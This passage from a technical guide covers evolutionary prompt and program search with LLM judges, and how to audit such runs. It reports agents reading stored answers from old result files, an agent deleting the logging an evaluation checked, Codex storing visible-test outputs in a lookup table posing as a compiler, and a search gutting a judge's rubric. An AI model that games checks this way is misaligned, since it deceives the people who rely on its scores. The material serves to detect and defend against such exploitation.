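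Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others on four benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. The average score rose by 12.4 points with GEPA's rule, by 6.1 when the search always bred from the best candidate, and by 5.1 when it kept the best four. Most of these benchmarks have reference answers or rules that code can apply. An exception is PUPA, where a system must answer users' questions without passing their personal details to an outside model, and the score combines response quality with how much information leaked. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the rule finds better prompts, but it provides little evidence about whether the search would exploit a judge.

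GEPA's rule limits exploits that work on a single case, but not those that work on every case. With 300 cases in the second set, a prompt that leads on only one is rarely chosen as a parent. The prompt that Wahi's search found, which opened every explanation with keywords that the judge scored highly, could have led on most cases and been chosen most often.

### A prompt that won by breaking the judge

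Wahi ran searches of this kind for several months and recorded eleven ways the evaluation failed. The searches used ten suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine suites involved reviewing contracts and other commercial documents, and the tenth involved rating code quality. Some searches improved the instructions of an agent that did the work. Others improved the instructions of an LLM judge and measured how far its ratings were, on average, from reference ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

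In an early version of the judge search, the LLM replaced a prompt's entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned free-form text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for every quality. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search selected the damaged prompt as the winner.

A constant can win like this because average error doesn't measure ranking. If four programs deserve scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, a constant score of 3 is off by 0.5 on average. A judge that gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1, even though it ranks them correctly. A ranking measure would have exposed the gutted prompt immediately, and so would a rule that fails any candidate that produces an unreadable rating.

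Scoring software can also penalize correct results. Another edit made an agent return its findings as a list instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the new format, which could reduce the pass rate to zero. It helps to record evaluation failures separately from candidate failures.

Each case in the compliance suites had three scores. Code compared the agent's verdict with a reviewer's, and an LLM judge decided whether the agent's reasons meant the same as the reviewer's. Code also compared the passage the agent quoted with the one the reviewer had marked. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two passages, their overlap is

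*J*(*A*, *B*) = (words in both) / (words in either),

and the quotation passed if *J* was at least 0.5. Suppose the reviewer marked a clause with 40 different words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered. The overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, so a good quotation fails. A search on this score would favour agents that copy out whole clauses.

Wrong labels do more damage in a small suite. In a suite of 17 cases, each label accounts for about 6 percentage points. Wahi's software for importing reviewers' decisions marked a clause as acceptable if a certain piece of text was missing, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. In one such case, the agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked tax clauses it needed, and the evaluation counted this as a mistake. The search then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which made the agent match the labels more often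 but do its job worse.

### Agents that read the answers

In Wahi's early tests, the agents could open files, and their working folders still contained results from previous evaluations. When an agent found a task ambiguous, it listed the folder's contents, opened a results file, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it. Wahi then deleted the files, removed the agents' tools and repeated the tests.

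| Suite | Cases | Score with access to the files | Score without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

The inflated scores also hid the differences between the suites. An agent that handled about a third of its cases looked as good as one that handled nearly all of them, so a search could only have selected for more reliable copying.

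Some program searches veto candidates after reading their code, but the same check on an agent's instructions might have missed this exploit. The agent found the files while it was working, so the instructions could have contained no hint of cheating. Only a log of the agent's actions would show what had happened. Removing the files is more reliable than reading the logs because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the behaviour.

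An agent that can edit its own code may be able to alter the evidence used to evaluate it. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports a case study that used its system to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which a model writes as if it had used a tool when it hadn't. The evaluation checked the agents' logs for signs of this. One agent scored highly without solving the problem by removing the logging that the check relied on. Agents gamed the check more often when the evaluation code wasn't hidden from them.

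The system ran its agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, which protect the host computer but don't ensure that the score is valid. The agents could edit their own logging code. An evaluator can prevent this by recording tool calls outside the agent's code and failing any agent whose log is missing or incomplete. The archive recorded every change, so people could trace a suspicious score back to the edit that produced it.

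### Planted cases

A mistake in writing one of the 47 contract cases exposed the copied answers. The case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop in the opening paragraph as a serious violation. No sensible analysis would produce that answer, so an agent that didn't copy would fail the case, but the agents that scored 100% had passed it.

Wahi now plants such cases and audits any agent that scores perfectly instead of promoting it. The method can detect unanticipated ways of reaching the answers because it depends only on the result, not on how the agent got it. It requires one extra case per suite.

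An agent that copies only some answers may skip the planted case. Passing that case should therefore raise an alarm even when the total score is below 100%. A planted case also can't detect an agent that fools the judge with keywords, unless the same trick gets the impossible answer accepted. Wahi notes that an agent exploiting the scoring could also deliberately fail the planted case, and doesn't rule out that this happened unnoticed.

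The planted case should be left out of the fitness score. If it counted towards the pass rate, an agent that copied the answers would earn an extra point. The LLM that writes new prompts shouldn't see this case among the failures either. The LLM might try to fix the failure by telling the agent to report full stops, much as the wrong tax label led the search to delete correct rules.

### The acceptance rule in PROCTOR

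Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, divides the work between a coordinating agent and three LLM roles that have no tools. The Critic reads the failed cases and explains the cause. The Optimizer drafts a small patch to the instructions. The Teacher, an LLM judge, decides whether the patch is clear, workable and likely to help on other cases. Only the coordinating agent can run tests or apply a patch.

Let *M* be 1 if a patch passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, and let *T* be the Teacher's verdict in the same form. PROCTOR applies the patch only if

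*M* = 1 and *T* = 1.

It then runs the training cases again and keeps the patch only if

*R*_new ≥ *R*_old,

where *R* is the share of cases that pass. A mechanical rejection overrides the Teacher's approval, never the reverse. The Teacher is therefore a veto, and its approval can't rescue a patch that breaks a rule or lowers the pass rate.

The order also puts the steps that need the least compute first. The mechanical checks need almost none. In a run on the 100-case suite, the exchange between the three roles used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the agent used about 45 million.

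The formulas don't show that the pass rate *R* is itself a learned score in the suites with free-form output, where an LLM judge decides whether each case passes. If a patch exploits that judge, *R* rises, and the last condition favours the patch. The mechanical checks can overrule the Teacher's assessment of a patch, but they can't correct the judge's verdicts.

Small suites weaken the condition further. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by up to one case, so a patch that breaks one case may survive if another passes by luck.

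PROCTOR surrounds this rule with five layers of protection.

| Layer | How it works | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test environment | The agent has no tools and no old results to read | Instructions to open a file can leave the agent stuck |
| Restricted roles | No role both proposes and applies a change, and the three LLM roles see only training cases | The Optimizer can learn what the Teacher likes over repeated attempts |
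| Mechanical checks | Code limits the number of edits and examples, looks for instructions to use tools, and confirms that the output format is unchanged | The search for tool instructions recognises only the wordings on its list |
| Frozen holdout | PROCTOR sets some cases aside and reads only their overall pass rate | Suites with fewer than 20 cases have none |
| Planted cases | A perfect score triggers an audit | An exploit can skip the planted case |

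Sealing the environment made the agent time out on four cases. Some instructions began by telling it to read a reference file, and it kept trying to do so without tools. An instruction not to use tools, added at the end of the section, fixed two of the cases, and moving a firmer version to the top fixed all four.

The held-out cases provided useful evidence in only one suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out cases. The other suites had only four to eight held-out cases each, too few to show more than a gross failure.

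PROCTOR also tries to keep the instructions from overfitting to the training cases. Any example in a patch must replace names and dates with placeholders and explain the principle behind the correct answer. The Teacher looks for runs of about ten words copied from a training case. It also decides whether a rule is likely to generalise, because code can't determine this from the rule's text. For example, a limit on contract length should hold for new contracts if it comes from company policy, but may not if it was inferred from three failed cases, even though the wording is identical.

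### What the layers caught and what got past them

Over about 50 rounds on the ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell | 6 | The Teacher had approved all six patches |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | The mechanical scan found the wording |
| The patch had too many examples | 2 | The Optimizer had followed its own instructions |
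| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | This was the gutted judge prompt |
| An agent passed the impossible case | 1 | It had copied the stored answer |

The count of rejections overstates the automatic checks' success. Two patches were rejected for extra examples only because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three per patch while the mechanical check allowed one. It is also doubtful that the checks caught the gutted prompt. Wahi includes it among their rejections, but elsewhere reports that the search promoted it and that only a human audit caught it.

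The six drops in the pass rate are the clearest evidence. One approved patch cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, and PROCTOR removed the patch after the new measurement showed the drop.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues also shows that reading a prompt is a poor way to predict its effect. They reversed GEPA's goal and searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt still asked for the answer in the same format, but added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which a reviewer would probably have called pointless rather than disastrous. Accuracy on 30 problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of replacing it with its answer.

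PROCTOR gives the Optimizer up to three attempts to produce a patch that the Teacher accepts, and keeps the earlier objections in the Optimizer's memory. If the Teacher wrongly accepted a bad patch 20% of the time and the attempts were independent, three attempts would raise the chance of accepting a bad patch to 49%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because the objections show the Optimizer what to change. A later patch may be better, or it may only be more likely to pass the Teacher's review. Wahi acknowledges this problem and limits the attempts partly because of it.

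Some of the failures can't be fixed mechanically. In one case, the agent reported an illegal three-year contract term, but the judge failed it for not mentioning a stray semicolon. In another, the judge rejected a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. Wahi lists both kinds of error as unsolved.

The study records one author's experience. Each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. A model produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code directories. Nobody else can repeat the tests because the software is private, and the study didn't compare its searches with the same searches run without the five layers. The incidents are still good evidence that these failures occur, but not of how common they are or how many the layers prevent.

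### Carrying a judge over to tasks without labels

PROCTOR needs labels for the task the agent is learning. JET, from Teng and colleagues, instead develops a judge on tasks with known results and uses it on related tasks whose results are unknown. The judge is a program in which code extracts facts from the log of an agent's actions, an LLM assesses those facts, and more code adjusts the score.

The tests used WebShop, a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million products. An LLM rewrote the judge for 20 rounds to bring its scores closer to the true rewards on 500 clothing tasks. Teng and colleagues chose the version with the lowest error on 300 other clothing tasks and froze it. The frozen judge then guided 40 rounds of search for a better shopping agent on 500 tasks from other departments, without access to the true rewards. A second set of 500 tasks was held out as a check.

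One customer wanted an ivory and blue rug, about 2 by 6 feet, for less than $130. The agent bought a suitable rug in the wrong size, which earned a true reward of 0.83. A judge with a fixed rubric gave it 0.32, partly because it wrongly objected to the price. The evolved judge gave it 0.83 and named the size as the only problem. These comments matter because the LLM reads them before writing the next agent.

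The table shows the average true reward over five runs. "Self-selection" means that the LLM writing the agents also graded them.

| Starting agent | Source of the scores | Search tasks | Held-out tasks | Fully correct purchases, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | Self-selection | 0.61 | 0.63 | 24.8% |
| Unimproved | Fixed rubric | 0.70 | 0.70 | 37.2% |
| Unimproved | Evolved judge | 0.78 | 0.79 | 50.6% |
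| Improved on clothing tasks | No further search | 0.63 | 0.64 | 27.6% |
| Improved on clothing tasks | Fixed rubric | 0.66 | 0.67 | 32.6% |
| Improved on clothing tasks | Evolved judge | 0.70 | 0.70 | 34.2% |

The evolved judge did best from both starting points, mainly because it led the LLM to write better agents. Very little of its advantage came from choosing the winner more accurately. If the search with the fixed rubric had always picked the best of its own agents, its average would have risen only from 0.697 to 0.705.

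The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. In a second series with the same tasks and search settings, an evolved judge with its comments reached only 0.70 on the search tasks and 0.69 on the held-out ones, about the same as the fixed rubric in the first series. Teng and colleagues didn't include the fixed rubric in the second series, so there is no direct comparison.

The second series shows the effect of a judge that guides a search badly. With the original, unevolved judge, the final agents averaged 0.28, about the same as the unimproved agent. When the LLM could rewrite the judge's prompt but not its code, they averaged 0.55. Removing the written comments from the evolved judge lowered its result from 0.70 to 0.66.

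A judge's average error on one kind of task doesn't show whether it will rank new agents correctly on another. On the clothing tasks, the original judge's average error was 0.148, slightly better than the fixed rubric's 0.158, so a calibration test on those tasks would not have predicted the worst of these results. The search guided by the fixed rubric reached 0.70 in the first series, but the one guided by the original judge reached 0.28 in the second. The difference between the two series doesn't explain a gap that large.

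The evolved judge's average error also rose, from 0.117 on clothing to between 0.168 and 0.184 on the other departments. It overrated complete failures by 0.30 to 0.40, while the fixed rubric overrated them by about 0.15. Complete failures were rare in these tests, but in a harder task where most agents fail, the same weakness could mislead the search from the start.

The search did not appear to inflate the evolved judge's scores. The judge gave the final agents an average score of 0.75, while their true reward was 0.78. Under self-selection, the LLM gave its own agents a score of 0.78, while their true reward was 0.61. But each run tested only 40 new agents, and averaging over 500 tasks removed most of the random error. A longer search might find more of the judge's consistent errors.

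A second test shows how much can depend on the task. The agent had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and the score was the share of the target the block covered. The LLM rewriting the judge worked out this rule in the first round, so the judge calculated the overlap from the positions in the log, which turned the learned score into a verifiable check. Starting from an unimproved agent, the search reached an average coverage of 0.77 with this judge and 0.62 with the fixed rubric. Even a perfect judge left the average well below full coverage, because the search hadn't found better agents to choose from.

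In both tests, the scoring rule stayed the same when the tasks changed. A shop that started to care about delivery time would need a different judge, and JET's results don't show whether the existing judge would adapt or keep rewarding the old goal.

### A staged gate that rests on the judge

JET corrected its judge against known rewards. The OpenEvolve search in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, which rewarded judge prompts for consistent scores, corrected its judge mostly against itself. For one log of an agent's actions, the fitness was

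*f* = *q* / (1 + σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the repeated scores. The factor *q* is 1 if the average score is within 0.2 of the initial prompt's average, falls steadily as the difference grows, and stays at 0.5 once the difference reaches 0.5.

The search tested each new prompt in two stages. In the first, the judge ran twice on one log, and the prompt advanced only if its fitness score exceeded 0.01. In the second, the judge ran five times on each of 15 logs. Program searches also use staged evaluators, but here both stages computed the score from the output of the judge under test, and neither compared it with a human label.

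The first gate also passes any prompt that returns two readable numbers. If scores run from 0 to 1, the most inconsistent pair of readings is a 0 and a 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Even with the lowest *q*, the fitness is then 0.5/1.71, or about 0.29, which is enough to pass. The gate can stop prompts that don't work at all, which was its purpose, but only if the software treats an unreadable answer as a failure. If it filled in a default rating, as Wahi's early software did, a broken prompt would be perfectly consistent and would pass.

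The second stage has a similar weakness. If a prompt led the judge to give every log the same number, the scores would have a standard deviation of zero. The prompt would earn full fitness on every log whose reference score was within 0.2 of that number, and at least half on the rest.

The published results suggest that the evolved judges didn't become more consistent by giving every log the same score. On logs of agents answering research questions, agreement between repeated readings of plan quality rose from 0.628 to 0.814 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement. On logs of a coding agent, agreement about how well it had used its tools rose from 0.539 to 0.743. Identical scores wouldn't do well on this measure, because it compares the variation between readings with the variation between logs, but the evolved judges could still be consistently wrong.

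People had already marked 239 errors in the coding agent's logs. A first stage could have required the judge to find a few of those errors and leave some sound steps unflagged. This check would have taken about as much work as reading one log twice, and the gate would have used some evidence that didn't come from the judge.

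## Auditing the run and accepting a winner

Fitness scores show how well candidates did on the checks and judges used to select them. To tell whether the candidates are really improving, the user needs measurements on cases that played no part in the selection. The user has to prepare these cases before the run, because a case that has influenced the search is no longer independent evidence.

### Setting aside held-out checks

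The user can divide the available cases into three sets.

- **Search cases** supply the fitness, and the search uses them in every round.
- **Audit cases** are held-out checks that the user runs on some candidates during the search. The results stay out of the fitness and the prompt, but they may lead the user to change the evaluator or stop.
- **Final cases** are held-out checks that the user runs once, on the finalists.

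A single held-out set isn't enough, because a user who acts on its results, for example by restarting the run until they look good, is in effect searching on the held-out cases by hand. The mathematicians that Bäuerle and colleagues studied set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, or over 200 each on average. They often launched a short exploratory experiment, watched it and restarted a modified version.

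The held-out cases should also differ in kind from the search cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built around this idea. The agent can see tests that each exercise one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test does all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. The courier company could test one-way streets, delivery windows and van capacity separately during the search, then audit its planners on days that involve all three.

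It is easy to forget to test inputs that a program should reject. *SpecBench* includes a test of a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler's developers had checked it with more than 900 valid C programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that defined the same variable twice.

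### Testing the tests

A held-out suite can also have gaps, so the user should try it on programs whose quality is already known. For example, the user can make 20 copies of a correct planner, each with one deliberate fault. One copy might drop a parcel when a van is full, and another might return stored answers for the search cases. The suite should pass the original and reject every copy. If it rejects only 16, the faults in the other four show which checks are missing. This trial can reveal before the run that a suite is too coarse, as most of Gozel's were.

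The user should also fix a stopping rule in advance, since it is hard to stop while the score is still rising. Google Cloud suggests pausing if the metrics show no clear trajectory after about 1,550 evaluations. That rule catches a search that makes no progress, but not one whose score rises for the wrong reason. Google Cloud's workflow also goes straight from convergence to production, with no separate step for held-out checks. The courier company could add a second rule to stop the search if fitness has risen over three audits in a row but held-out quality has not.

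### Watching the gap

During the run, the user evaluates some of the top candidates on the audit cases and plots the results beside their fitness. Zhao and colleagues define the gap for a candidate *c* as

Δ(*c*) = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Suppose the courier company audits its ten best planners every ten rounds and gets these averages.

| Round | Search cases passed | Audit cases passed | Gap (points) |
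|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| 20 | 82% | 73% | 9 |
| 30 | 91% | 74% | 17 |
| 40 | 97% | 69% | 28 |

A steady gap, as in the first two audits, may only mean that the audit cases are harder. By round 30, fitness is still climbing but the held-out pass rate has almost stopped rising, and by round 40 the planners are getting worse. This widening gap is the warning sign, and the round-30 planners are probably better than the round-40 ones.

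The gap alone can mislead, because a program that fails everything has a gap of zero. If fitness includes a judge's grade, fitness may be on a different scale from the held-out pass rate, and then only changes in the gap over time are informative.

### How large the gap can get

*SpecBench* measured the gap in about 2,000 runs of three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. An outer search loop used the visible pass rate to choose which version of the program to develop next. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose reference program had more than 25,000.

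The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size predicted the gap only loosely (*R*² = 0.21). Most programs from systems like AlphaEvolve are much smaller than the largest of these tasks, so the smaller figures probably fit them better.

Selection can discard good work. In one run to build a C compiler, the search first produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search chose it over the genuine compiler. A held-out audit would have shown the gap between visible and held-out pass rates jumping from 10 points to 97.

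Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. A gap between the visible and held-out scores shows that the visible score overstates quality, but someone has to read the failing cases to find out why.

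An earlier experiment, in an appendix to *SpecBench*, tracked the problem over time. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was each program's speed in isolation, and the real test was whether a full training job ran faster. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap may not be exploitation, since speeding up one small part of a job can make no noticeable difference to the whole.

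### Evolution control

Engineers faced a similar problem before LLM judges existed. When a true evaluation took hours of simulation, they fitted a *surrogate*, a fast model that predicts the true fitness, and used it to guide most of the search. Yaochu Jin and colleagues use the term *evolution control* for the rules that determine when to use the true function instead. *Benchmarking Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Recommender Systems* (2019) describes its two main forms.

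- **Individual-based control.** In each generation, the true function evaluates some candidates and the surrogate evaluates the rest. Choosing the candidates that the surrogate rates highest can reduce the cost further.
- **Generation-based control.** The true function evaluates every candidate in some generations, and the surrogate handles the others.

*Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (2025) uses a leaner form of generation-based control. The surrogate guides the search alone for a fixed number of generations, and then the true function evaluates only the surrogate's top-rated candidate. The system adds the result to its archive and retrains the surrogate. Retraining improves the surrogate in the regions the search has reached, as *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022) explains.

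A long stretch without true evaluations is risky. *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an inaccurate surrogate can push the search in the wrong direction until a true evaluation corrects it. *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (2017) describes an algorithm that adjusts the length of the stretch according to the surrogate's previous error, so that true evaluations resume sooner when the surrogate has just predicted badly.

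The same rules can apply to a learned score if the user treats a slow benchmark or a panel of people as the true function. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates per round for 50 rounds, and a person needs ten minutes to rate one. Rating the top five in each round takes about 42 hours, while rating all 100 in every fifth round takes about 167 hours. The first plan covers the top ranks, where overrated candidates collect, but it misses good candidates that the score has underrated. Also rating one or two random candidates per round would help find them.

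Once the user has refitted the learned score to these ratings, the ratings are part of the search, so the audit needs other cases. Otherwise, the gap will look smaller than it is.

### What a clean audit shows

Suppose a share *p* of the candidates is faulty and the user audits *n* of them at random. The chance that all *n* are sound is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 9.5% of candidates are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 5% chance of containing none. So if all 30 are clean, the share of faulty candidates is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 clean candidates, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If one of the 30 is faulty, the limit rises to about 15%.

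The calculation assumes that the held-out suite catches every fault. If it catches 80%, as in the example with 16 of 20 broken planners, 30 clean results put the limit at about 12%.

The calculation also assumes independent draws from the population, which an evolutionary search rarely provides. If the 30 candidates belong to three families and each family shares its faults, the audit is closer to a sample of three, for which the limit is 63%. The top candidates are the best place to look for exploitation, but they aren't a random sample, so their failure rate doesn't apply to the whole archive. A low failure rate in the archive is also weak evidence about the winner, so a user who wants to assess both needs a separate sample for each.

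### Why the winner needs fresh cases

Suppose 50 candidates are equally good and each would pass 80% of cases in the long run. On a test of 200 cases, a candidate's pass rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 86%. That overstates its quality by 6 points, even though no candidate exploited a flaw in the scoring.

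This figure assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but candidates scored on the same test usually fail many of the same cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement falls to about 3 points. Picking from a shortlist of five candidates with independent errors also gives an overstatement of about 3 points.

Fresh cases remove this bias because they had no influence on the choice, but ordinary sampling error remains. With 200 fresh cases, a pass rate of 80% has a margin of about 5.5 points either way, and reducing the margin to 3 points takes nearly 700 cases.

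### Responding to a gap

If code can detect the failure that caused a gap, the user can add a check for it. Checking a general rule is safer than checking only the failing case, which a candidate can pass by treating it as an exception. Because the failing case has now influenced the search, the audit set needs a new case to replace it.

Adding visible tests doesn't always narrow the gap. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the held-out suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that could solve the problem but lacked the signal. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so the 26-point drop amounts to about three tests. A gap can also shrink without the program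 improving, because harder visible tests lower the visible score.

If the learned score is wrong in a way no rule can express, people can grade some of the overrated candidates along with sound ones of similar fitness. The user then refits the score, checks it against judgements it wasn't fitted to, and rescores the whole archive. If an exploit has spread, the user also runs the new check on the whole archive to remove the exploit's lineage.

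The user should stop the run when held-out quality has levelled off and nobody can fix the cause, and then take finalists from around the peak of the audit curve. In the courier example, that means round 30, even though the planners from round 40 have higher fitness.

Asking the LLM to look for exploits in its own work gave mixed results in the earlier experiment in *SpecBench*, which showed the model its search history and added any warning to later prompts. A review after every new best score cut the share of runs with only apparent gains from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-processor tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of programming-contest problems. When reviews came at random, a 15% chance per step helped on the graphics-processor tasks but 10% and 20% did not, which may be mostly noise.

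### Searching for the failing case

A system can also look for failing cases itself. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) evolves rules for problems such as online bin packing. Every five generations, it pauses and runs a second evolutionary search, without an LLM, to find a problem instance that the current best rule handles badly. It adds this instance to the evaluation set, rescores the whole population and continues.

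The new problem must lie within a set distance, ε, of the nearest original problem. Without this limit, the second search could choose problems that the rule will never be used on. *RAISE* describes the mix of item sizes in each problem as a list of proportions, and measures the distance between two problems as the average absolute difference between their lists.

Liu and colleagues evolved the rules on five problems and tested them on five other distributions of item sizes. The table gives the average share of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, for problems with 5,000 items.

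| Method | Extra bins |
|---|---|
| EoH, a search on a fixed set of five problems | 4.776% |
| Best fit, the standard rule | 1.948% |
| EoH-S, a search on 128 varied problems | 1.828% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 2.859% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.671% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.021% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.930% |

The rule from the fixed set did much worse than best fit on unfamiliar problems. All four versions of *RAISE* improved on that rule, but only two beat best fit and only one beat EoH-S. The 1.671% figure is the best of the four results on the test data, so it probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

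An ablation gives stronger evidence for the search itself, since removing the search raised the average across all problem sizes from 1.95% to 3.60%. How much the distance limit matters is less clear. Dropping it gave 2.01%, but skipping only the step that moves distant problems back to the boundary gave 5.96%. On job scheduling and vehicle routing, the advantage over other LLM-based methods was small, and EoH did slightly better with 15 vehicles.

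*RAISE* can add problems freely because code scores any packing exactly. With an LLM judge, a low score on a case might come from a weakness in the candidate or a mistake by the judge, and a person would have to decide which before adding the case to the search.

### Where score gains come from

Even a real gain in score may not come from a new idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 iterations. An LLM sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. A person also labeled 200 of the edits without seeing the LLM's labels, and the two matched exactly on 74.5% of them.

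The most common type of edit changed numerical constants, such as a step size or the number of restarts. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. Adding or removing an external library had 3.6 times the odds of an improvement, compared with about 1.6 times for making the code more efficient or replacing its main algorithm. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier.

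Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their constants, using a standard optimiser and 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the final best of the whole run. In one geometry problem, the run had reached 0.521, and tuning a mid-run program gave 0.886. On mathematical tasks, a user could therefore often stop earlier and tune a promising program. But tuned constants may overfit the search cases, so a tuned program needs the same held-out tests as any other.

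The search had no access to the contest problems' private test cases. In 9 of 30 system-problem pairs, the final program had a better public score than the starting program but a worse private rating. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, despite a better public score.

### Accepting a winner

The user shortlists perhaps three to five programs from different lineages and runs them, along with the program already in use, on the final cases. Comparing results case by case is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose the leading new planner passes 170 of 200 cases and the existing one passes 160. If the new planner fixes 18 failures and causes 8 new ones, two equally good planners would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. A company that can't tolerate new failures might care more about the 8 than about the net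 gain of 10.

For qualities that code can't test, people should compare the finalists without knowing their scores or which program is new. An LLM judge can help if it comes from a different model family and gave the search no grades or comments. In their review of related benchmarks in *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues report that LLM judges detected exploits better than held-out tests did in one benchmark, but that GPT-5.2 caught only 63% of exploits in another. Judges from different families can also share errors, as Zhou's panel did. An objection from the new judge is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its approval adds only a little confidence.

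Someone should also read the code. Any programmer who opened the file would spot the lookup table that passed for a compiler, whatever its score. Whether this is practical depends on how much code the search was allowed to write. Cheng and colleagues say they readily understood the evolved solutions in all their case studies, where the evolved part was often small. AlphaEvolve programs can run to more than 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues relied less on the code than on the objects the programs built and pictures of them. That works for a mathematical construction because the object is the finished product, but a planner will get new inputs every day, so its code matters as well as its past routes.

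Tracing the winner's history can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, the typical chain from the starting program to the final best had four steps on contest problems and six on mathematical ones. A reviewer can read these edits in order, focus on those that raised the score most, and undo any that seem suspicious to see how the held-out results change.

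If the review leads to a change in the program, the new version needs another fresh set of final cases before it can be accepted, because the first set has already been used.
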